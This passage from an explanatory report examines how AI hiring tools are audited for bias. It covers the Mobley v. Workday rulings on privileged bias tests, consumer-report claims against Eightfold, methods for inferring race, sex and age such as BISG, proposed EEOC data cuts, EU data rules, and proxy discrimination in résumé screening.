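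That argument is stronger for the choice of data and comparisons than for the results. A lawyer's decision to compare applicants over and under 50 may reveal a legal strategy, but the gap between the two groups is a fact about the software. Beeler treated the data, code and results the same way. She also relied on a declaration from one of Workday's lawyers about how the tests worked, and the plaintiffs could not easily check that declaration without seeing the tests.

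Accounts of the court order differ on whether Workday had to produce the raw data behind its bias audits. PYMNTS, summarizing a note by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday had to produce the historical data. Houston Harbaugh's account and *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, do not mention this requirement, and both describe the bias-testing data as privileged.

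### Records that sit with the customers

With enough applicant data, the plaintiffs could have run their own tests instead of relying on Workday's. Federal rules require a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and Workday's systems store the job applications submitted to its customers. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday's standard contract lets it disclose a customer's data when the law requires it, and a court order would meet that condition.

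Beeler held that control means a legal right to obtain the data on demand, and that Workday had not agreed to such a right. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) attributes the result almost entirely to the contract, which gives each customer ownership of its content and keeps that content in a separate part of Workday's systems. Customers can also go to court to stop a disclosure.

The plaintiffs therefore had to subpoena the employers, and some of those employers told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate but did not order either side to produce the data. An employer that refuses a subpoena may have to defend that refusal in court, so the plaintiffs could still obtain the records. But they may have to negotiate with each employer separately, and the records could arrive in different formats with different fields missing.

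The two rulings together are a greater obstacle than either would be alone. Privilege normally hinders the opposing party very little, because that party can get the facts from another source, but in *Mobley* that source was hundreds of companies that were not in the case.

The plaintiffs objected to Beeler's order on 12 June. A district judge overturns a magistrate's ruling of this kind only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law. On 24 June, Lin found that the order was neither and called it "well-reasoned". She had separately asked Workday to answer the argument that it possessed the data, regardless of who controlled it. Houston Harbaugh, which follows the case closely, reports no separate outcome on that point. Other courts don't have to follow Beeler's order, but companies will cite it often because it is the most detailed federal ruling so far on privilege and AI bias tests.

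Workday did have to hand over its EEO-1 reports, which count employees by job category, race and sex, and its filings with the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which oversees federal contractors' employment practices. Beeler thought these could show what Workday knew about possible disparities, because the company uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. They are poor evidence of what the tools do, because a workforce count leaves out rejected applicants and includes people hired before the tools existed.

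The plaintiffs had also asked for the group-membership data (a record of each person's race, sex or age) that Workday used when it evaluated its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and Beeler accepted this in an earlier order, in May 2025. The order does not explain how the company measured differences between groups without it.

### Testing for bias through lawyers

Law firms quickly issued advice based on the May ruling. Maatman and colleagues tell companies to run bias tests under the direction of counsel. Favro adds that companies should share the results only with lawyers and the technical experts working under them. Houston Harbaugh recommends separating tests for legal advice from tests for compliance. The practice predates the ruling. A month earlier, Ogletree (2026) advertised a webinar on how to "structure attorney-directed analyses" of workforce data and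 preserve privilege.

A company that follows all this advice can test its tool privately first. If the result is good, it can commission a second test for customers or regulators. If the result is bad, it can try to fix the tool or do nothing, and an applicant may never learn about the first test. A favourable bias test that a vendor publishes could therefore be one of several. Restricting the results to lawyers can also make the tool harder to fix, because the engineers who could correct a disparity may not be allowed to know its size.

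The argument for privilege is that companies would test less without it. If a test finds a gap between groups, the result can be used as evidence against the company that paid for it, which gives companies a reason not to test. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Upjohn*, saying that privilege encourages the frank exchange that lawyers need to keep a company within the law. Some New York employers kept their audits private, which suggests that control over publication matters to companies.

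Nobody has measured how many tests companies would stop running. Companies also have other reasons to test, such as customers' questions and the rules in New York and California. A secret test helps applicants only if the company acts on the results. Courts could preserve most of the incentive to test by shielding the lawyers' analysis while making sure plaintiffs get the applicant data to do their own. *Suboh* allows this, but the ruling on control prevented it in *Mobley*.

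A company can also lose the privilege. The plaintiffs said Workday had lost it by advertising its bias tests in a public "AI Fact Sheet", by failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and by giving test data on a HiredScore feature to an outside auditor. Beeler held that mentioning the "mere existence" of the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough. Workday had not argued in court that the tests showed its tools were fair. If it did, it would be relying on the tests while withholding them from the plaintiffs, and the judge could order it to produce the data behind them.

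A defendant that has tested only through lawyers must choose between keeping the tests private and not using them at trial, or relying on them and opening them to the plaintiffs' expert. A test result that a company is willing to defend in court deserves more weight than one that appears only in its marketing, because someone with a reason to find mistakes has had the chance to check it.

### *Mobley* since the summer of 2026

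Lin's other rulings in 2026 mostly favoured the plaintiffs. In March she held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. She did not accept that Congress's failure to pass an amendment expressly covering applicants showed that the law excluded them, HR Dive reports. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately because an appeal would not end the case any sooner, according to *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026).

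On 22 June she let claims under California's employment law proceed, including claims by people who lived and applied outside California. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs, trains and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* stress that she treated Workday as potentially liable for its own conduct, even where the customer would not be liable under California law. She also struck out a late attempt to sue Workday over its own hiring. That ruling should not affect the workforce reports, which Beeler had found relevant under either theory of the case.

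The plaintiffs have since asked to represent nationwide classes, covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and moved to decertify the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of those people "there is no evidence" that its AI ever scored or screened them. It says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the data from discovery contains no ages. Workday adds that customers switch on and configure the features individually, and that their recruiters decide whom to reject.

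The earlier rulings partly caused this. Proof that a tool scored a particular applicant would normally be in the employer's data, which Workday did not have to produce. But the plaintiffs' lawyers also lost months in which they could have pursued the employers, and Workday can fairly point out that the plaintiffs have not proved their case.

Workday also says that the applications described in the plaintiffs' sworn statements had the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the challenged features and the nearly 500 that had not. This does little to show that the software doesn't discriminate, because people join a lawsuit like this after employers turn them down, and their accounts would look much the same either way. Testing for discrimination would require the success rates of all applicants to both sets of employers. However, fewer than one in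 five of those employers had enabled a challenged feature, so a rejection through Workday's website is weak evidence that its AI was involved.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she decertifies the age group, its members could still sue individually, but few could afford an expert on the software.

### Scores as consumer reports

In January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the vendor Eightfold AI in a California state court. Their legal theory does not require them to prove discrimination. They say Eightfold gathers information about applicants, some of it from beyond their applications, and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each person matches a job. They argue that this score is a "consumer report" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the federal law on credit and background checks.

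The Act's definition covers not only credit but also information about a person's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that a consumer reporting agency supplies for employment decisions, among other purposes. An agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply such reports to others.

If the Act applies, an employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get their written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights. The agency must let people see their files on request and investigate anything they dispute, usually within 30 days. Wilful violations carry damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of loss, so a vendor that scores millions of people could owe large sums.

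Eightfold responded publicly that its platform uses data that candidates have chosen to share or that its customers provide, and that it does not scrape social media. If that is true, the company can argue that it is not a reporting agency because it supplies software that employers use to analyse their own applicants. The applicants can reply that the Act covers businesses that evaluate information as well as those that collect it. Their position would be much stronger if discovery showed that Eightfold added data from other sources.

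In October 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance close to the applicants' view, then withdrew it in May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the statute. No appeals court has decided whether this kind of score is a consumer report. The case is still new, so anyone citing it should check the docket for recent rulings.

A win for Kistler and Bhaumik would give auditors only limited help. The Act lets an agency withhold "risk scores or predictors" when people request their files, and a vendor could argue that match scores fall under this exception. The copy of the report that an employer gives applicants before rejecting them is a better source. An auditor could collect several hundred of these, but they would come only from people about to be rejected, so they could not show how often each group succeeds. The right to dispute a report mainly lets applicants correct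 factual errors, such as a job that the software attributed to the wrong person, and gives them no clear way to contest how a model weighs accurate facts.

### What stays hidden after the evidence comes out

Even when plaintiffs obtain everything they asked for, a protective order usually keeps most of it from the public. Researchers have the best chance of seeing evidence when a party files it in support of a motion. In the Ninth Circuit, a company that wants to seal documents attached to a motion closely connected with the merits must give compelling reasons, and a judge may require it to redact a few passages instead of the whole document. Outsiders can ask the court to unseal the rest. The expert reports from each side are usually the most useful filings, because the experts describe their data and methods and criticize each other's mistakes.

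A settlement can end the case before those reports reach the court. The parties commonly agree that the plaintiffs' lawyers will return or destroy confidential material and that the company admits no wrongdoing. A judge has to approve a class action settlement, so its terms are public, but they usually deal with money and future conduct. iTutorGroup settled with the EEOC in 2023 for $365,000 and denied wrongdoing. The public learned about the payments, training and monitoring the company had agreed to, but got no applicant records showing how many people of each age it had rejected.

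Plaintiffs suing a hiring vendor could negotiate a settlement that requires it to publish selection rates, though they might have to accept less money in return. Meta agreed to similar terms in 2022 to settle a Justice Department suit over housing adverts. It promised to reduce the demographic differences between the people eligible to see an advert and those who saw it, and to let an outside reviewer check the results.

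## Measuring gaps when race, sex or age is not recorded

An auditor who has every application and every decision still can't calculate an impact ratio if the records don't include applicants' race, sex or age. The missing ages in *Mobley* are one example. Profiles scraped from job sites rarely include race. American employers usually ask for race and sex on a separate voluntary form, which many applicants leave blank. Vendors often don't collect this information, which lets them say that their models never used it.

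When race, sex or age is not recorded, an auditor has to ask people or guess. A guess based on names, addresses, photographs or dates is called an inferred group label. Most outside audits of real candidates depend on these labels, and errors in them can hide a real gap or create a false one.

### Where labels come from

Auditors judge other methods against self-reported data, whose main weakness is that people can decline to answer. If applicants who expect discrimination are less likely to state their race, the rates for those who do answer will not represent the whole group. Under New York City's guidance on Local Law 144, auditors may not infer the missing answers, which is one reason so many published audits leave people out.

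Even official race labels have been guesses for much of their history. When the EEOC began collecting workforce figures in 1966, it told employers to judge race by looking at people and discouraged them from asking. It made self-identification the preferred method only after 2005. The categories have also changed. Under the 1973 instructions for state and local governments, people with origins in the Indian subcontinent counted as white. An auditor comparing old and new figures needs to check whom each category included at the time.

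Auditors usually infer sex from first names. This works well for names such as Mary and John, but badly for names that both sexes use. It also works badly for many Chinese names, because writing them in the Latin alphabet removes the characters that often indicate sex. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) tested several name-based tools against the self-reported sex and race of 19,924 academics. The tools made errors much more often for some groups than for others, so a tool with a low average error rate can still have a high error rate for the group an auditor is studying.

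Inferring sex from photographs has a similar problem. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classified faces by sex. They misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Newer software is more accurate, but many profiles have no photograph, and the people who post one may differ from those who don't.

Auditors usually estimate age from graduation year. If they assume that people finish a first degree at 22, they will estimate that a 2012 graduate is about 36 in 2026, but a person who graduated at 35 would be about 49. The method therefore underestimates the age of late graduates and can wrongly count them as under 40, the age at which federal protection begins. Older applicants also have a reason to omit the date, so applicants with no age estimate are probably older than the rest.

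The best label depends partly on the kind of discrimination the auditor is looking for. A recruiter who rejects people with Black-sounding names acts on perceived race, which a label based on the name may capture better than self-report does. A disparate-impact case concerns how a practice affects members of a group, regardless of what anyone perceived, so a label based on the name is only a substitute for self-report.

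### Combining a surname with an address

The race of many Americans is hard to infer from surname alone. In the 2010 census, about 71% of people called Smith were white and 23% were Black. In 2009, Marc Elliott and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method that estimates race from surname and address together. They designed it for studies of health care. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later used it to check for discrimination by car lenders, who are generally barred by US law from asking borrowers about race.

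BISG starts with the racial mix of people who have a given surname and adjusts it for where the person lives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to a given race. The second is the share of people of that race who live in that place, usually a census block or a slightly larger area. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the auditor multiplies the two terms for each race and then scales the results to add up to 1.

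Suppose 60% of people with a surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. The person lives in a place that holds 0.1% of all members of group A and 0.4% of all members of group B. The products are

A: 0.60 × 0.001 = 0.0006
B: 0.40 × 0.004 = 0.0016

and the probability that the person belongs to group A is 0.0006 / (0.0006 + 0.0016), or 27%. The surname pointed to A, but the address outweighs it.

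The multiplication is valid only if surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. That isn't true where, for example, Korean and Indian families live in different suburbs, because both are categorized as "Asian" but they share few surnames. The census figures also describe residents rather than applicants. If people in group A were twice as likely as people in group B to apply for this kind of job, the probability in the example would be 43% instead of 27%. Many online profiles give only a metropolitan area, and knowing that someone lives in greater Chicago helps much less in estimating their race than knowing their block.

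Even with an accurate probability of 27%, an auditor can mislabel many people. Among 1,000 people like the one in the example, about 270 belong to group A. If the auditor assigns each person to the more likely group, all 1,000 are labeled B, and about 270 of those labels are wrong.

### How random errors hide a gap

Suppose a tool advances 30% of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 20% of the 1,000 in group B. The true impact ratio is 0.67. The auditor doesn't know who belongs to which group, and a quarter of the labels in each group are wrong at random. The applicants labelled A are then 750 real members of A and 250 members of B, and the measured rates are

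labelled A: 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 20% = 27.5%
labelled B: 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 20% = 22.5%

The measured ratio is 0.82, so a tool that clearly fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. Mixing the groups makes their rates more alike, whatever the sample size. The z statistic also falls from 5.2 to 2.6, and the auditor would need about four times as many applicants to restore it.

An auditor who knows the error rate can partly correct the measured gap. If the groups are of equal size and have the same random error rate e, the true gap is the measured gap divided by (1 − 2e). Here, 5 points divided by 0.5 gives the true gap of 10 points. But the auditor has to estimate e, typically by asking a sample of people for their race and comparing their answers with the labels. A sample of 400 would leave e uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so the corrected ratio could be anywhere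 from about 0.61 to 0.71, before allowing for chance variation in who applied. That range is precise enough to reverse the verdict in this example.

*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) describes a similar method that LinkedIn developed for its own members. It combines BISG with a small survey in which members reported their race, and uses encryption and added noise to protect individual answers. An outside auditor can also run a survey, but has to find people willing to answer, and those who do may not be typical.

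### When errors exaggerate a gap

The correction works only if the errors are unrelated to the outcome, which is often not the case when race is inferred from addresses. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues (2019) set out to explain why lending audits that used such labels tended to overestimate gaps.

In a hiring example, two districts, North and South, each have 1,000 applicants. Group A makes up three-quarters of the applicants from North and a quarter of those from South, and the rest belong to group B. The auditor labels everyone from North as A and everyone from South as B, so a quarter of the labels in each group are wrong, as before. This time, the tool ignores race but favours people who live close to the office, advancing 30% of applicants from North and 20% from South.

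The auditor measures rates of 30% for group A and 20% for group B, a ratio of 0.67. But a quarter of group A lives in South and a quarter of group B in North, so the true rates are 27.5% and 22.5%, and the true ratio is 0.82. The error rate is the same as in the first example, but here the auditor overstates the gap instead of understating it. This happens because the members of group B who live in North, whom the auditor has labelled A, do better than the rest of their group. The auditor therefore has to know both how many labels are wrong and whether the mislabelled people fare differently from others in their group.

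Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities directly instead of turning them into labels. An applicant from North would count as three-quarters of a person in group A's selection rate and a quarter of a person in group B's. They show that any remaining error depends only on whether people with the same surname and address but different races have different outcomes. In the district example they don't, so the weighted estimate is exactly right. When race itself drives the decision, weighting makes the estimate worse because it spreads every applicant across both groups.

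Another method fits a straight line that predicts an applicant's chance of advancing from their probability of belonging to group A. The estimated gap is the difference between the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1. The table shows the results of all three methods for the two examples, assuming the labels in the first come from the same two districts.

| What the tool responds to | True gap | Likelier label | Weighted by probability | Straight line |
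|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, whatever the district | 10 points | 5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| District, whatever the race | 5 points | 10 | 5 | 20 |

No method is right in both rows, and an auditor could not tell from the selection data alone which row applies. An auditor who reports a single figure has made an assumption about how the tool discriminates, often without stating it.

### Bounds on the true gap

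An auditor can instead report the full range of gaps consistent with the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor who has one dataset with names, addresses and decisions, and another, such as the census, with names, addresses and race. They prove that the two together generally cannot determine the gap, and show how to calculate the narrowest range certain to contain it.

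The first example shows how wide that range can be. The tool advances 275 applicants from North and 225 from South. If all 500 belong to group A, the selection rates are 50% for group A and zero for group B. At the other extreme, the 500 could include every member of group B in North and 225 members of group B in South, for rates of 47.5% for group B and 2.5% for group A. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 50 percentage points in favor of group A to 45 in favor of group B, so the audit doesn't establish which group is at a disadvantage.

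Better predictors of group membership narrow the range of possible ratios a great deal. If 99% of North's applicants belonged to group A and 99% of South's to group B, and the tool still advanced 30% of A and 20% of B, the same reasoning would put the ratio between 0.62 and 0.73. The auditor could then say, without assuming anything about how the tool works, that it fails the four-fifths rule on these applicants. But few American surnames and neighbourhoods separate groups that sharply.

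*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2025), by Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, offers a more practical compromise. It studies audits by the Internal Revenue Service, which does not record taxpayers' race. The paper uses both the weighted estimate and the straight line, and shows when the true gap must lie between them. In hiring, this is guaranteed if two conditions hold. Among applicants with the same probability of belonging to group A, those who belong to it must advance at least as often as those who don't. Within each group, applicants with a higher probability of belonging to A must advance at least as often as those with a lower one. Both conditions hold in the two examples above, where the true gap is at one end of the range. Elzayn and colleagues checked the equivalent conditions against North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and concluded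 that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a wide range that still excludes equal audit rates.

Cory McCartan and colleagues propose a different method in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, first released in 2023. It assumes that surnames don't affect the outcome among people who share the same race, location and other recorded traits. The method can then estimate racial differences by comparing outcomes across surnames within the same neighbourhood. In a test on North Carolina voters, it reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84%. The assumption is reasonable for tax deductions or party membership but much riskier for hiring. An auditor may be looking for a résumé-screening algorithm that marks down distinctively Black names, and such an algorithm would violate the assumption by treating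 a Black applicant called Washington differently from one called Smith.

A reader of a published audit can check where the labels for race, sex or age came from, how many people had no label, how often the labels were wrong in each group, and whether the result holds under a different assumption about the errors. The error rate in each group matters most, and it is the only item that requires new data. An overall accuracy figure for the labels, such as 90%, is not enough to show that a measured gap is real or that a finding of no gap is reassuring.

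### What federal reports and records show

The need for inferred labels may soon grow in the United States because the EEOC plans to end two kinds of records that identify race and sex. Losing one would affect hiring auditors much more than losing the other.

The first kind consists of six reports that large organizations send to the agency. The best known, the EEO-1, covers private employers with at least 100 employees. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end all six, along with the duty to keep the records behind them. The second kind consists of records that employers keep for themselves under the Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 rules that contain the four-fifths rule. The EEOC has a separate plan to end those record-keeping duties.

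| Record | Whom it counts | Shows selection rates? |
|---|---|---|
| EEO-1 | Employees of larger private employers, by job category, race and sex | No |
| EEO-2 | Applicants to and participants in some apprenticeships; not collected since 1981 | In part |
| EEO-3 | Members, applicants and job referrals at larger local unions | In part |
| EEO-4 and EEO-5 | Employees of state and local governments and of public schools | No |
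| EEO-6 | Employees of colleges and universities; not collected since 1993 | No |
| Uniform Guidelines records | Applicants and people selected, by race, sex and ethnicity | Yes |

An EEO-1 report leaves out rejected applicants, so it is more useful for deciding which employers to examine than for judging a hiring tool. An employer whose workforce differs sharply from those of similar local employers may deserve closer testing. None of these reports breaks people down by age.

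The records required by the Guidelines show how many people applied and how many got through, which are the two numbers needed to calculate a selection rate. According to the law firm Ogletree (2026), the EEOC's plan would end the duty to keep these records, as well as documents showing that a test predicts job performance. *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026), an alert from the law firm Seyfarth, points out that the Guidelines and the EEO-1 have together given employers their legal basis for asking applicants about race and sex. If both were gone, some employers would probably stop asking.

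### The argument over ending them

The EEOC's proposal on the reports gives three main reasons. The first is that employers who have to report imbalances to the agency may discriminate to correct them, for example because they fear enforcement, while employers with balanced figures may wrongly assume that they have obeyed the law. The second is that the reports make employers sort people by race, so the Constitution requires them to be narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. The agency argues that collecting data from employers that nobody has accused of anything does not meet that standard. The third is cost. The EEO-1 costs the agency about $3.9 million a year, and Ogletree cites the agency's 2023 estimate that employers spend 5.2 million hours and $273 million a year on it.

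Two Republican commissioners voted for the proposal on 21 July, and Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat, voted against it. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026), Kotagal said the data shows patterns that individual complaints do not, and helps the agency decide which complaints need a wider investigation. She also said there was no evidence that the reports themselves cause discrimination. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) quotes her as saying that the agency was "kneecapping its ability to protect workers".

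Kotagal is right about the evidence on causation. The proposal cites two lawsuits in which white men said they lost their jobs during efforts to change the workforce's make-up. Those cases suggest that some employers act unlawfully on representation targets, but not that filing an EEO-1 led them to. The agency's stronger argument is that a raw imbalance proves little, because a workforce count reflects who applied, who stayed and who lives nearby as well as who was turned away.

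The agency also says that it can request records from a particular employer once someone files a charge. But if the employer never asked applicants for their race, an investigator would find only application forms and outcomes, and would have to estimate race from surnames, as an outsider would. The proposal would keep the general duty to preserve employment records but remove race and sex from some of them. For example, employers would still have to list apprenticeship applicants, but would no longer have to record their race or sex.

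Ending the EEO-1 could also create doubt about which groups auditors must test under New York City's Local Law 144. The law uses the EEO-1 categories in section 1602.7 of the federal regulations, and the proposal would delete that section. A court might well decide that the categories in force when the city passed the law still apply, but the city could avoid the dispute by writing them into its own rules.

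### Whether either change is final

No final rule on either change had been reported by early December 2026. The EEOC held a public hearing on the reports on 11 August and took comments until 24 August. It had received nearly 1,500 comments by mid-August, and it must consider the comments before it adopts a final rule. The plan for the Guidelines' record-keeping is at an earlier stage. The agency's timetable gave July 2026 for a formal proposal, though Ogletree warns that such dates are only aspirations. The Unified Agenda, the federal government's list of planned regulations, includes both plans, under RIN 3046-AB37 (the reports) and RIN 3046-AB45 (the Guidelines' records).

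The EEOC did not open its website for the 2025 reports in May 2026, when employers expected it to. The regulations still required employers to file by 30 September (Seyfarth, 2026), but it is unclear whether the agency will ever collect the 2025 data.

If the EEOC rescinds its reporting and recordkeeping requirements, states may replace some of the lost data. *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026) lists California, Illinois and Massachusetts among the states that already collect workforce or pay data. A 2026 Colorado law requires employers with at least 100 workers to file EEO-1 data with the state from July 2027, even if the federal report ends. These state laws mostly cover employees, so they would preserve workforce figures better than applicant records.

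Employers may also choose to keep collecting the data. Paretti and colleagues advise them to keep disclosure voluntary, to hide the data from anyone making hiring decisions, and to have lawyers direct the analysis, which can keep the results from outsiders.

### Sensitive data in the European Union

In Europe, the GDPR forbids organizations from recording or otherwise processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on this list, so an auditor can study them under the ordinary data protection rules, but an audit by race must qualify for an exception.

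Inferring race from a name probably does not avoid the restriction. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the restriction can cover information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, such as the name of someone's partner, which can reveal sexual orientation. An auditor who attaches a BISG-style probability to a named applicant is trying to reveal ethnic origin. The main exceptions are explicit consent and research that EU or national law permits. Volunteers in a study can consent, but people whose profiles an auditor has scraped have not, and applicants may feel unable to refuse a prospective employer.

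The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Article 10(5) lets the provider, normally the vendor, process sensitive data if that is strictly necessary for this purpose. The vendor has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed the data and delete it once it has corrected the bias.

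Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius examined the case for such an exception in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023). Organizations that want to test for ethnic discrimination often have no lawful way to do it without an exception, but allowing one means more companies will hold lists of people's ethnicity, which thieves can steal and the companies can misuse. The conditions in Article 10(5) address much of this second concern, but the one that keeps the data from other parties also prevents an independent auditor from repeating the vendor's calculation.

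The exception belongs to the rules for high-risk systems that EU lawmakers have postponed to December 2027. When the European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, it also proposed extending the exception to organizations that use AI systems, including employers, so anyone relying on the exception should check the amended text. An outside auditor can still ask a vendor to calculate selection rates by ethnic group and release only the totals, since totals that identify nobody are not personal data. The auditor then has to trust that the vendor assigned people to the right groups and calculated the rates correctly.

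## Inputs that stand in for race, sex or age

A vendor can truthfully say that its model never receives applicants' race, sex or age even if the model screens out one group more than another. Deleting these traits from the data leaves the inputs that stand in for them, and a model trained on past hiring decisions will use any that help it reproduce those decisions.

### A gap caused by one input

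Suppose a tool rejects everyone who has taken a career break and passes half of the other applicants. If 400 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men have taken a break, the tool passes 30% of the women and 45% of the men, an impact ratio of 0.67, even though it has no data on sex. The gap disappears if the auditor compares only people with the same break status.

| Applicants | Women who pass | Men who pass |
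|---|---|---|
| No career break | 300 of 600 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) |
| Career break | 0 of 400 (0%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |
| Everyone | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

The comparison within each row shows that the tool treats men and women with the same record alike. This is a fair way to judge the tool if a break makes people worse at the job, as it might where skills go out of date quickly. If breaks don't affect performance, the comparison hides the problem, because it controls for breaks when the rule about breaks is what screens women out. An applicant in a disparate-impact case would be challenging that rule, so the case should start from the overall ratio of 0.67.

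Published audits sometimes report gaps between groups only after "adjusting" for applicants' characteristics. If a tool doesn't use sex and always gives the same inputs the same score, adjusting for all of its inputs must produce a gap of zero between men and women, even if the tool scores women lower on average. To interpret an adjusted gap, readers need to know which characteristics the auditor adjusted for and whether there is evidence that each one matters for the job.

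A career break is a fairly poor predictor of an applicant's sex. If you guessed that everyone with a break was a woman and everyone else was a man, you would be correct for 1,300 of the 2,000 applicants, or 65%. The gap is large because the tool gives the break so much weight.

### Signals spread over many inputs

Inputs that are each weakly related to race, sex or age can predict it accurately when combined. Suppose an employer knows 25 unrelated yes-or-no facts about each applicant, and each fact is true of 60% of men and 40% of women. Guessing an applicant's sex from one fact is right 60% of the time. Guessing from the majority of the 25 is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 such facts this rises to about 98%. Real inputs overlap, so more are needed for the same accuracy, but a model that reads résumés may use thousands of words as inputs.

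Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls these overlapping signals "redundant encodings". Because of them, deleting the obvious proxy inputs often fails. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that if a trait helps predict the outcome and nothing else captures the same information directly, a model without the obvious proxies will use less obvious ones. For example, an insurer's model without genetic test results or family history might use people's spending and television habits instead.

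### Amazon's résumé model

Most of what the public knows about Amazon's abandoned résumé model comes from one news report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data covered ten years of applications, most of them from men.

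By 2015 Amazon had realized that its hiring system was not rating candidates for technical jobs neutrally. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to ignore those terms. One source said the technology also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Such verbs are harder to find and neutralize than "women's" because few developers would think to look for them.

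Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin gives no selection rates or test results, so outsiders can't tell how large the gap was or whether any woman lost a job because of it. It is also unclear whether bias ended the project. The sources said the models often recommended unqualified people, with results "almost at random", and that executives lost hope.

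Later accounts sometimes go further than Dastin's article. Ramírez-Bustamante and Páez write that after Amazon corrected the algorithm, it detected applicants' sex in other ways. Dastin's sources said only that the correction did not guarantee against other forms of discrimination, and Dastin does not say whether the algorithm favored certain verbs before or after the correction.

### Résumés with the names removed

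Employers often remove names from résumés before screening them, but the rest of the text can still reveal an applicant's sex or ethnicity. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) generated nameless résumés for 100 job adverts in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from four ethnic groups. This produced 4,100 résumés, with identical qualifications for each job.

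Language models could infer ethnicity and sex from the added details, with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for sex. (An F1 score combines how often a model's guesses are right with what share of each group it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The models inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages. Removing the other details hardly changed Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score of 0.972, but removing the languages as well cut it to 0.130. The models inferred sex from hobbies and activities.

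The 18 models in the study also tended to favour candidates whose details suggested Chinese or white men. Asking the models to explain their decisions sometimes made the disparities larger. But Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as baking for women and building computers for men. Many real résumés contain fewer clues, so the scores are probably close to the upper limit of how well a model could infer race and sex from them.

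The software that writes a résumé can also add clues to the applicant's sex. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) paired each of 30 anonymous profiles of German jobseekers with 40 names and had language models write the résumés. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles, such as *Beraterin* for a female consultant, with one form for both sexes. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could still reliably tell the résumés written for men from those written for women. It was much worse at telling résumés written for Turkish names from those written for German names.

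Because the underlying profiles were the same, the differences came from the language models' wording. Applicants who ask a chatbot to write their résumés may therefore be giving employers a clue to their sex that remains after the name is removed. Leininger and colleagues did not test whether this clue would affect a screening tool's output.

Removing names can still help. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of five models in a Japanese setting, found a bias in favour of women and identified the name as the main source of information about sex. Telling the models to disregard names and gender did not remove the bias.

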